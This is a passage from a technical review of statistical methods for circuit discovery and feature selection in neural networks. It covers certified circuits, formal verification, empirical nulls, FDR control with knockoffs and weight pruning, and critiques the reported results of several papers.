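According to the paper's theorem, the label cannot change, but this argument proves only that a certified unit would still win a simple majority vote. A unit whose share falls from 0.96 to 0.60 keeps its majority, but its label changes from "in" to "abstain" and it leaves the circuit. A unit with a share of 0.94 could also rise above 0.95 after an edit and join the circuit.

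A certificate is wrong if the unit's true share of the votes is not above τ. The test's failure probability of 0.001 could apply to each unit separately or to all of them together. Applied separately to 32,491 edges, it would allow about 32 wrong certificates on average. The published algorithm uses the Bonferroni correction, so the chance of even one wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. This does not limit the number of null units in the circuit. With the correction, 3,840 units and τ = 0.95, a unit needs about 98% of the 1,000 votes to be certified.

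### How the certified circuits performed

Anani and colleagues first searched ResNet-101, an image classifier, for the channels that recognise each of 100 kinds of object. For each kind, they removed every channel outside this circuit and measured accuracy on images of that object. The certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and had an average accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for ordinary circuits, which kept 70%, and 0.78 for the intact network.

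The score has two weaknesses. The researchers measured it on the same images they used to find the circuits, and only on images of the object each circuit was meant to recognize. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would therefore get a perfect score for crocodiles. On a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers tend to mislabel them, the certified circuits scored 0.94 and the intact network 0.07, so the circuits are not reproducing what the network does with those images.

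The tests on GPT-2 Small used new prompts. For indirect object identification, both kinds of circuit answered every prompt correctly, but the certified one had 58% fewer edges (about 4,200 instead of 9,700). For Greater-Than, the certified circuit had 75% fewer edges.

Part of this saving comes from tuning. Anani and colleagues tried three values each of τ and d for every task, reported the combination with the best accuracy, and chose the smaller circuit when there was a tie. Since accuracy reached 100% on all three tasks, the reported sizes may be the smallest of several tied results. The ordinary method had no such settings to tune.

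The tuned deletion rates, d, were also very high. For indirect object identification, d was 0.95, which leaves about five of the 100 prompts in each subsample and gives a certificate for nine edits. For Greater-Than, d was 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average, so the edges that pass are those that rank highly on almost any single prompt.

At that rate, about 37% of subsamples contain no prompts. If the discovery method returned no edges for these, no edge could get the required 90% of the votes, so the result depends on how the software handles empty subsamples. Redrawing until a subsample contains at least one prompt would change the probabilities the formula is based on, and the certificate for 50 edits would no longer follow from it.

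A certificate that covers only a few edits also gives little assurance about a new dataset. A bootstrap sample drawn from 100 prompts omits about 37 of them, so it differs from the original dataset by about 37 edits. The nine edits certified for indirect object identification are far fewer than the resampling used by Méloux and colleagues would require.

### Why a stable edge can still be spurious

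Voting removes units that the discovery method picks on some subsamples but not others. In the circuit for digital watches, it removed channels that respond to hands and wrists, and accuracy rose by 26%. This works because only some photographs of watches show a wrist. If every photograph in the dataset showed one, the method would pick the wrist channels on nearly every subsample, and they would be certified.

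Prompts that share a template cause the same problem here as in stability selection. An edge whose effect EAP-IG consistently overestimates can also appear in nearly every circuit. To tell whether a stable edge contributes to the task, the researcher has to compare its effect with a null distribution.

### Certificates from formal verification

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a single circuit agrees with the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

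The search starts with the whole network and removes one unit at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. On four small image networks, all the resulting circuits held throughout the region. When the search checked only sampled inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits held throughout the region, depending on the network. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for circuits checked on samples.

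Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the values that replace the removed units. Certifying a circuit this way took up to 90 minutes. They didn't test any language models, and verification programs can't yet handle large ones.

Repeating a search may not find the same circuit again, even if that circuit was verified and has no unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. The network adds the units' values and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The output always equals x₂. One unit computes x₂ directly, so it matches the network on every input by itself. Another pair of units computes x₁ and "x₁ or x₂ but not both". Together they also match the network on every input, but removing either one breaks the circuit. Neither circuit has an unnecessary unit or edge, and the two circuits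 don't overlap.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

If a network contains interchangeable routes like these, low overlap between circuits doesn't mean the search has failed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the correct next word is D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a control set that followed natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

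Circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, and none of the models reached the 0.8 threshold. Yet each circuit was almost exactly as accurate on prompts from another run as on those from its own run, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. This alone doesn't show that the circuits share a mechanism, because any two circuits that perform the task well on new prompts would pass this test, including the two disjoint ones in the example above.

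The edges that the circuits shared are better evidence. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost exactly as well as the full circuits. Edges found in only one condition had an accuracy of zero alone. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they were not specialised for rare or common words.

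Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training, depending on the first word of the prompt. In the six networks where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.79 and circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

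Keeping only the edges that appear every time can lose most of a circuit's accuracy. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. A threshold of 95% of the votes could have the same effect, because equivalent edges can divide the votes so that none reaches the threshold, as near-copies do in stability selection. The certified circuits for GPT-2 kept their accuracy, so this was not a serious problem there.

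The comparison also has to remove every edge outside the circuit. A common shortcut is to keep all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest model, this shortcut raised the accuracy of the common edges by 85 percentage points and made an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

A circuit can also be stable and faithful while combining largely unrelated mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this with an equal mix of two tasks, addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

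| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful on each task as the circuit made for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Bootstrap samples would probably not reveal the mixture, because each would draw about half its examples from each task and so give similar average scores.

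The same thing can happen within one task. The researchers wrote variants of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. One variant, for example, had three people instead of two in the "Mary and John" sentences. They then tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

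Overlap predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither. To find out whether two circuits are interchangeable, a researcher has to run each on the other's prompts.

A researcher who doesn't know in advance which prompts differ can look for groups in the edge scores. The proposed method records which edges account for 99% of the total score on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar edges, and finds a circuit for each cluster. It separated different tasks perfectly. Within a single task, it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, and in four of these the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random splits of the same prompts produced a visible boundary in two of the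 seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits, even though the researchers gave the method the number of variants to look for.

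## Testing edges and whole circuits against a null distribution

A researcher can test whether an edge matters to the task by comparing its score with a *null distribution*, the range of scores expected from edges that don't matter. The number of edges that pass this test depends heavily on where the null distribution comes from.

### Couplings between attention heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores connections using only the network's weights, without running any prompts. Attention heads read from and write to the *residual stream*, a vector (of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small) that carries information between layers. If an early head writes in the directions that a later head reads, the two can communicate. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, the coupling is

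C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. Its square is an average of the squared cosines between the two heads' directions, weighted by how strongly each head uses them.

If the two heads' directions were randomly oriented relative to each other, C² would average exactly 1/768, or about 0.0013. Wang also derives the exact standard deviation of C² for each pair. Subtracting 1/768 from the observed C² and dividing by this standard deviation gives a z-score against the *theoretical null*.

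GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes in an earlier layer than the other. Each pair has three possible connections, because the earlier head can feed the later one's queries, keys or values. The z-score was at least 2 for 61% of the query connections, 55% of the key connections and 25% of the value connections, an average of 47%. An average of 42% scored −2 or lower, which means the two heads' directions overlap less than expected by chance.

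In an untrained network, only about 2% of connections had a z-score above 2, so the theoretical null describes random weights well. But training moves almost every pair away from a random orientation. Keeping every edge with z ≥ 2 would give a map of about 13,400 edges, and a moderately stricter cutoff would not remove many of them, because their median z-score was between 15 and 18.

### Estimating the null from the scores

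Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed estimating the null distribution from the scores themselves. He had 444 z-scores testing whether each of six HIV drugs causes mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus. In theory, the null scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But the central peak of the actual scores matched a normal curve with a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20, probably because of unmeasured differences between patients. For scores near −3, the estimated share of null cases was about 10% under the theoretical null and 61% under this *empirical null*.

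Wang fits a separate empirical null to each group of similar connections, such as all key connections between heads three layers apart. Each connection in a group gets the score

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the group's couplings from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the couplings are normally distributed.

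Suppose a group has a median coupling of 0.040 and a MAD of 0.006, and one pair has a coupling of 0.070. Against the empirical null, the pair's z-score is 0.030 / 0.0089 = 3.37, and its one-sided p-value is about 0.0004. Suppose also that the theoretical standard deviation of C² is 0.0001. Against the theoretical null, the same pair has a z-score of 36, and even a pair at the group's median scores 3.0, compared with zero against the empirical null.

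Wang then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at q = 0.05 to each of the three connection types. The rule keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%, with cutoffs between z = 2.8 and z = 3.2. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of the median and MAD would remove 61% of these edges, because a few very strong couplings inflate the standard deviation by up to a factor of five.

### What the empirical null assumes

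Efron's method is meant for problems where at most about 10% of the cases are interesting. If 10% of a group's pairs were very strongly coupled, they would pull the median up and widen the MAD, and a pair that should score 3.2 would score about 2.7. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, proved that robust estimates work well for independent scores with a normal null of unknown mean and spread, provided interesting cases are rare enough. When they are too common, no method can both control the FDR and match the power available when the null is known. Roquain and Verzelen consider the usual methods questionable when about 10% of cases are interesting. Wang's procedure keeps 7.6% of the connections in Pythia-2.8B, which is not far below 10%. Wang doesn't use it for connections from the token embedding, because almost every head reads the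 embedding.

The p-values are also valid only if the uninteresting couplings follow a normal curve far from the centre, where the median and MAD provide no information. On a normal curve, 0.13% of scores exceed 3, so about 38 of the 28,512 connections would pass a cutoff of 3 by chance. If the true figure were 0.5%, about 143 would pass, or 14% of a list of 1,051. Nobody could see this problem in the data, because the extra edges would look like discoveries.

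Edges that share a head are also dependent. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a study of connections among 80 biological neurons, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to account for such dependence. For 9,504 pairs, this correction would divide Wang's q by about 9.7.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a discovery means only that a coupling is unusually strong for its group. The z-scores would be the same if training had doubled every coupling in the group, and no connection would stand out if they all mattered equally. The 5% limit therefore applies to the share of selected edges that belong to the ordinary bulk of their group, and some edges in that bulk may matter to the network.

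Wang tested the map by ablation. The selected edges divide the heads into groups. One group has 30 heads, including the five that contribute most visibly to copying repeated text. Ablating these 30 heads reduced the model's copying ability by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. This supports the grouping but doesn't test any single edge. An edge in the map shows that two heads could communicate, but they may not do so on a given prompt.

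### Three strict tests of a finished circuit

Other tests start from a circuit that someone has already found. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three strict tests of this kind.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the full model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
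- **Independence.** Removing the circuit should remove the ability. The null hypothesis is that the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary edges. For each edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons.

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. Having too little data therefore makes it easier to pass. For example, a circuit that outscores the model on only 24% of prompts would pass the equivalence test about 73% of the time if the test used ten prompts. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails.

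Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits built into artificial networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones. Two of those four were the GPT-2 Small circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than. The other two, from small language models, were an induction circuit, which copies repeated text, and a docstring circuit, which fills in variable names in Python documentation.

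| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | none (identical scores) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

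### Trimming a circuit with the minimality test

The minimality test needs irrelevant edges for comparison. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the average absolute change in the score. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits. They assume that a random path contributes nothing, which is reasonable if few edges in the network matter for the task.

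The test then compares each edge of the circuit with these reference edges, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. In a circuit of 100 edges, it would flag an edge as unnecessary unless the edge's effect was larger than that of at least about 8,900 of the 10,000 reference edges.

A researcher can trim a circuit by removing the edges with the smallest effects first and tracking the circuit's faithfulness. The Greater-Than circuit lost about half its edges, and the indirect object identification circuit about 20%, with little change in faithfulness. The researcher should recompute the effects after each removal, because if two edges are redundant, each looks unnecessary while the other is present.

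The Bonferroni correction here limits the chance of removing an edge that belongs in the circuit. It doesn't limit the number of null edges that stay, which is what a reader of the circuit would usually want to know. For that, the researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis and give each edge a p-value for being irrelevant:

p = (1 + number of reference edges with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of reference edges)

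*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for comparing an explanation with explanations of randomised networks. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to these p-values gives a list of edges to keep. With 10,000 reference edges, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. This is low enough for a circuit of 100 edges, where the strictest threshold at q = 0.1 is 0.001.

### Testing a circuit on the prompts that produced it

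These p-values are valid only if a null edge in the circuit is no more likely to have a large effect than a reference edge. As with a shortlist of latents, this condition fails when the researcher finds and tests the circuit on the same prompts, because null edges usually enter the circuit by having large effects on those prompts. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this practice double dipping and traces warnings about it to the 1940s.

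Suppose a network has 10,000 edges, all null, and a researcher keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests at the 5% level is 0.0005. On the prompts used for scoring, about five of the 10,000 edges will have p-values that low by chance, and all five will be among the 100. The expected number of false selections is therefore about five, while the correction is meant to keep it to at most 0.05. Testing the 100 edges on new, independent prompts restores that limit.

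Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit on a dataset from the researchers who had discovered the circuit. Among the circuits from trained networks, it had the best results on the strict tests, and some of that advantage may come from the choice of data.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also designed two easier tests. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits, and the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. The *partial necessity* test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

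Beating random circuits of the same size is easy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. At the size where these circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they beat random circuits by 86 to 94 percentage points in all four models, so the random circuits recovered essentially nothing. A circuit of 500 edges would pass such a test even if 450 of them were null, as long as the other 50 did the task.

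The test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger, but the indirect object identification and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Even a random circuit that large can easily miss an essential edge, so this result shows that the chosen edges matter together, but it doesn't show that each of them is needed.

In the removal test for both GPT-2 tasks, replacing every edge in the model with its value from a corrupted prompt oddly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues set the edges to zero instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

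### Putting a confidence limit on fidelity

A researcher may care less about beating random circuits than about how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, estimates the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated source of prompts and a stated set of interventions. For the sentences about Mary and John, the score is the clipped recovery mentioned earlier:

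recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. In the patched run, the model's input is the corrupted prompt, but the circuit's heads take their values from the clean prompt.

The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a new one after every prompt. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. To build the sequence, the researcher repeats the single-latent betting for each possible value m of the average, replacing the margin δ with m and letting the gambler bet in either direction. Each interval contains every m whose gambler has less than 20 times the starting money.

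A simpler method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 could have. After 2,000 prompts, its interval extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate. The betting interval extends only about 0.005, because most recovery scores were close to 1 and varied little. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to reach a given target. The reduction would be smaller for a circuit that works perfectly on some prompts and fails on others.

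The framework also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. The researcher then weights each result by the intervention's intended probability divided by the probability actually used, which keeps the average correct. If an intervention should make up 1% of the tests but the researcher uses it in 15.7%, each of its results gets a weight of 0.064. Asiaee keeps the weights below a fixed limit by drawing a set share of the tests, 70% in the main experiments, from the intended distribution.

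In tests on an image classifier, this adaptive sampling, which followed past failures, needed more runs than ordinary sampling. Showing that a borderline compressed network had a fidelity of at least 0.90 took a median of 3,800 runs with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with ordinary sampling. Showing that a poor one had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 118 runs with adaptive sampling and 88 with ordinary sampling.

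### Choosing the smallest circuit that clears the target

Asiaee certified five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The table shows how many prompts it took for the lower confidence limit to pass each target.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 | Prompts to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
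| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Three heads, the name movers, recover almost as much as 13 because their values from the clean prompt already include what earlier heads computed. The task also depends on those earlier heads, so a researcher who wants the complete mechanism needs a stricter score, such as faithfulness with every other edge corrupted.

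Whatever score they use, researchers usually choose the size from the estimated score alone. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) picks the smallest circuit whose accuracy on 2,000 validation examples is within 0.05 of the full model's. Measured against the original model's accuracy, all 96 chosen circuits met this standard on the validation examples, but only 91 did on 1,000 new ones. Noise in the new examples may explain some of the five failures, but picking the smallest circuit that passes also favours circuits that passed by luck.

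A confidence limit corrects for this:

1. Find circuits of several sizes on one set of prompts, and fix the score and the target.
2. Run all of them on new prompts and compute a lower confidence limit for each. With K circuits and a total error of 5%, give each limit an error of 5%/K.
3. Choose the smallest circuit whose lower limit is above the target.

The chosen circuit can miss the target only if at least one of the K limits is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With an accuracy near 90%, 2,000 examples and ten sizes, a circuit must score about 1.7 percentage points above a fixed target to qualify.

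For the five GPT-2 circuits, each limit can have an error of at most 1%, so a gambler has to reach 100 times the starting money instead of 20 times. Since wealth grows exponentially, this takes roughly 54% more prompts. The three-head circuit would need about 1,300 prompts to certify a recovery of 0.95, and the nine-head circuit about 640. The researcher would therefore choose nine heads with 1,000 prompts and three with 2,000.

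The researcher can avoid the correction by testing the circuits in a fixed order, from largest to smallest, and stopping at the first one that fails to clear the target. Each limit can then use the full 5%, because the researcher can choose a wrong circuit only if the test wrongly passes the first one that truly misses the target. But a single failure leaves all the smaller circuits untested. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 0.95, the search would stop at the seven-head circuit and never reach the three-head one, which needs only 840 prompts.

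## Selecting inputs and removing weights in a regularised network

The methods described so far select units in an already trained network. Researchers can also build selection into training, usually to select the network's inputs, such as the genes or measurements from which it predicts an outcome. To limit the FDR for the inputs, they train the network on every input together with its knockoff, then use the trained weights to measure the importance of each. Some researchers also use the weights to shrink the network itself, but that step has no error control.

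### Originals and copies in one network

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed the originals and copies into an ordinary network as 2p separate inputs. This approach had very little power, and it found none of the ten relevant inputs in simulations with a nonlinear outcome, 1,000 observations and 200 or 400 inputs.

DeepPINK adds a layer with one filter per input. The filter for input j computes zⱼXⱼ + z̃ⱼX̃ⱼ and passes the result to an ordinary network. The two weights start out equal, and the original and its copy share every later weight, so they compete only through zⱼ and z̃ⱼ. After training, the score is

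Wⱼ = (zⱼwⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼwⱼ)²

where wⱼ comes from multiplying the later weight matrices together. The usual knockoff threshold then gives the list. In the same simulations, DeepPINK found all ten relevant inputs, with an FDR of 4% or less against a target of 20%.

Multiplying the matrices ignores the nonlinear functions between the layers. A network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons (which return zero for negative inputs), one with an incoming weight of 1 and the other with −1. The products along the two routes cancel, so wⱼ is zero although the output depends entirely on x. Such cancellation reduces power, but it doesn't by itself raise the FDR, because it affects originals and copies alike.

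The FDR guarantee requires that exchanging an input with its copy also exchanges their importance. In *GRIP2*, Zou and Tian (2026) prove this for networks whose penalty treats all 2p inputs alike. Swapping two columns of the data has the same effect as swapping their first-layer weights, so the best solution stays the same apart from that swap. Training starts from random weights, so a single run may not be exactly symmetric, but drawing the starting weights of originals and copies from the same distribution is enough. Training on the originals first and adding the copies later would break the symmetry.

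Symmetry doesn't help if the copies are poor. On smartphone sensor data with approximate copies, Zou and Tian found that DeepPINK often exceeded its target FDR. On HIV data with a target FDR of 5%, DeepPINK selected nothing, while their own method found 22% of the known resistance mutations and a lasso-based method found 19%.

### Pairs of inputs

An input may matter only in combination with another. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) uses the paired layer to look for pairs of inputs whose joint effect is more than the sum of their separate effects. It scores each pair from the weights or the second derivatives of the output, and uses pairs that contain copies as controls.

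If both inputs in a pair are irrelevant, there are two ways to replace one of them with its copy and one way to replace both. The number of high-scoring pairs with one copy, minus the number with two, therefore estimates the number of false pairs. This also works if one of the inputs is relevant.

Standard interaction scores tend to be high for two relevant inputs that don't interact, because each input is important on its own, but low for pairs that contain a copy. Using the pairs with copies as controls therefore underestimates the number of false pairs. In simulations with a target FDR of 20%, the standard scores had almost perfect power but didn't control the FDR.

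DeepROCK corrects the raw score sᵢⱼ by dividing it by the importance of the two inputs:

Sᵢⱼ = |sᵢⱼ| / √|sᵢsⱼ|

Suppose two relevant inputs that do not interact have importances of 4 and 9 and a raw pair score of 6. The first input and a copy with an importance of 0.25 have a raw score of 1. Both corrected scores are 1, so the false pair no longer scores higher than the control. With this correction, the FDR stayed well below 20% in the simulations. The evidence for FDR control is empirical, since nothing guarantees that the corrected scores of false pairs and controls always have the same distribution.

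On fruit-fly data with a 10% target, DeepROCK selected 17 pairs of proteins using the weight-based score. Nine were on a list of well-established interactions, and three more were in a database of experimental results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other five may be indirect interactions, in which two proteins are linked through a third.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, found the same failure in other types of model, including transformers, and corrected it in a similar way. They also report that their method controls the FDR even when the copies are made by shuffling each input, which is not valid in general. However, the simulations appear to have drawn the inputs independently, which would make shuffled copies valid, so this result gives little evidence about correlated inputs.

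### Scoring each weight by the penalty it survives

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure importance by the strength of the penalty. Their network takes all 2p originals and knockoff copies as inputs, and its loss includes an L1 penalty of strength λ on the weights in every layer. They retrain the network at many values of λ and record for each weight Z, the largest λ at which the weight is still non-zero.

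They turn these values into a list of inputs in three ways:

- The **one-layer filter** adds up Z over all the weights leaving an input. Wⱼ is the larger of the totals for the original and the copy, with a minus sign if the copy's is larger. If the totals are 0.9 and 0.5, Wⱼ is 0.9.
- The **multiple-layer filter** multiplies each total by the input's entry in the product of all the weight matrices. Wⱼ is the difference between the squares for the original and the copy.
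- The **aggregated filter** trains the network ten times on the same data and keeps inputs that either of the first two filters selects in at least half of the runs. A combined version pools the votes from both filters and requires only a quarter of them.

Several details weaken the claim to control the FDR. The threshold leaves out the 1 in the numerator, so it doesn't limit the FDR itself even with perfect copies. The recipe for the copies comes from the original knockoff method, whose guarantee covers linear models with normal noise. The one-layer filter also counts ties in favour of the original over its copy, which breaks the symmetry if the values of λ are far apart.

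Voting can also add errors. The expected number of false selections can be up to twice the average for a single run if an input needs half of the votes, and up to four times that average if it needs a quarter. The e-value method of Ren and Barber, described earlier, combines runs while keeping the FDR limit, but it also needs valid copies.

### The simulations

The table gives some of the results for 100 inputs and a target FDR of 10%. Each cell shows the reported FDR, then the power.

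| Filter | 33 relevant, normal inputs, two classes | 33 relevant, chi-square inputs, two classes | 10 relevant, normal inputs, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 0.00, 0.43 | 0.12, 0.34 | 0.00, 0.30 |
| Multiple-layer | 0.15, 0.94 | 0.22, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.80 |
| Aggregated one-layer | 0.00, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.61 | 0.29, 1.00 |
| Aggregated multiple-layer | 0.00, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.42 | 0.00, 0.70 |
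| Combined | 0.00, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.85 | 0.29, 1.00 |

These networks had one hidden layer of 264 neurons. Adding a second hidden layer of 128 neurons reduced the combined filter's power from 0.97 to 0.48 for normal inputs and two classes. On data with 33 relevant inputs, the combined filter selected 32 of them and no irrelevant ones. The ordinary linear knockoff filter found four relevant inputs, and DeepPINK selected three inputs, one of which was relevant.

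Some of the figures can't be right. In the last column, single runs of the one-layer filter found 30% of the relevant inputs on average. At most 60% of those inputs could then have appeared in at least half of the runs, yet the aggregated filter is listed as finding all of them. Another entry gives an average FDR of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which is impossible for a quantity that is never negative. The appendix has columns with 150 and 200 relevant inputs out of 150. If all 150 were relevant, no selection could be false, but the listed FDRs reach 0.25.

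Even if we accept the other results, the FDR often exceeds the 10% target. With inputs from a skewed gamma distribution, the reported FDR reached 0.29 in settings that are at least possible. The copies match the variances and correlations of the inputs but not their skew, so a null input and its copy aren't interchangeable. The simulations all used independent inputs, so they don't test how the filters handle correlated inputs.

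### The breast-cancer data

Liao and colleagues also applied the filters to 569 tumour samples with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, using a target of 1%. The one-layer filter kept 13 measurements and the multiple-layer filter kept ten. The aggregated versions kept seven and two, with only one in common, and the combined version kept 21.

A target of 1% has little meaning with 30 inputs. Knockoff+ would need at least 100 selections to meet it. The less strict rule can meet it only if no input has a W at or below minus the threshold, so any target below 1/30 gives the same list. Even with perfect copies, up to one null input on average would enter before the first negative W, which is about 14% of a list of seven.

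The measurements are also strongly correlated, because they include the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei, and perimeter is almost proportional to radius. Using the same d for every input then makes every copy nearly identical to its original, so chance probably strongly influenced which measurements scored higher than their copies.

Nobody knows which measurements are relevant, so Liao and colleagues compared prediction accuracy. A network using the seven measurements selected by the aggregated one-layer filter was 97.63% accurate, and removing some of its weights raised the accuracy to 98.25%. With the two measurements DeepPINK selected, accuracy was 95.61%. These accuracies don't show how many of the selected measurements are irrelevant.

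### Removing hidden weights

To shrink the network, Liao and colleagues rank all its weights by Z and delete a fixed share with the lowest values, which was 30% in the breast-cancer networks. The network for the one-layer filter had 13 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, so it had 140 connection weights. Deleting 42 left 98, and two hidden neurons lost all their incoming weights. Accuracy fell only from 97.67% to 97.64%. In the network with the two measurements from the aggregated multiple-layer filter, accuracy fell from 83.33% to 79.82%.

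The sizes given for the other networks are inconsistent. The network with seven inputs should have 80 weights, and 30% of 80 is 24, but the table lists only 12 removals.

The FDR target doesn't apply to removing weights, because hidden weights have no knockoffs. The researcher sets the share to delete, here 30%, and the procedure removes that share whether 5% or 95% of the weights are unnecessary.

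### What would a false hidden neuron be?

An input such as cell radius exists independently of the network, so whether it adds information about the diagnosis is the same question for every network trained on the same measurements. A hidden neuron, by contrast, exists only because of a particular training run.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten hidden neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, so "neuron 7" in one run has no particular counterpart in another. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged. An L1 penalty on every layer removes some of this freedom. If a neuron's incoming weights have absolute values that sum to 8 and its outgoing weights have absolute values that sum to 2, rescaling both sums to 4 lowers the penalty from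 10λ to 8λ. But the penalty doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, and retraining can still produce a network that computes the outcome in a different way.

A hidden neuron's activation is computed from the inputs, so if we called a neuron null whenever it added no information beyond them, every hidden neuron would be null. We also can't judge a neuron by comparing its weights with those of a "true" network, because real data don't come with one. Even in the simulations of Liao and colleagues, the network that generated the outcomes had a different structure from the one they trained, so there were no matching hidden weights to check.

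### Problems with retraining

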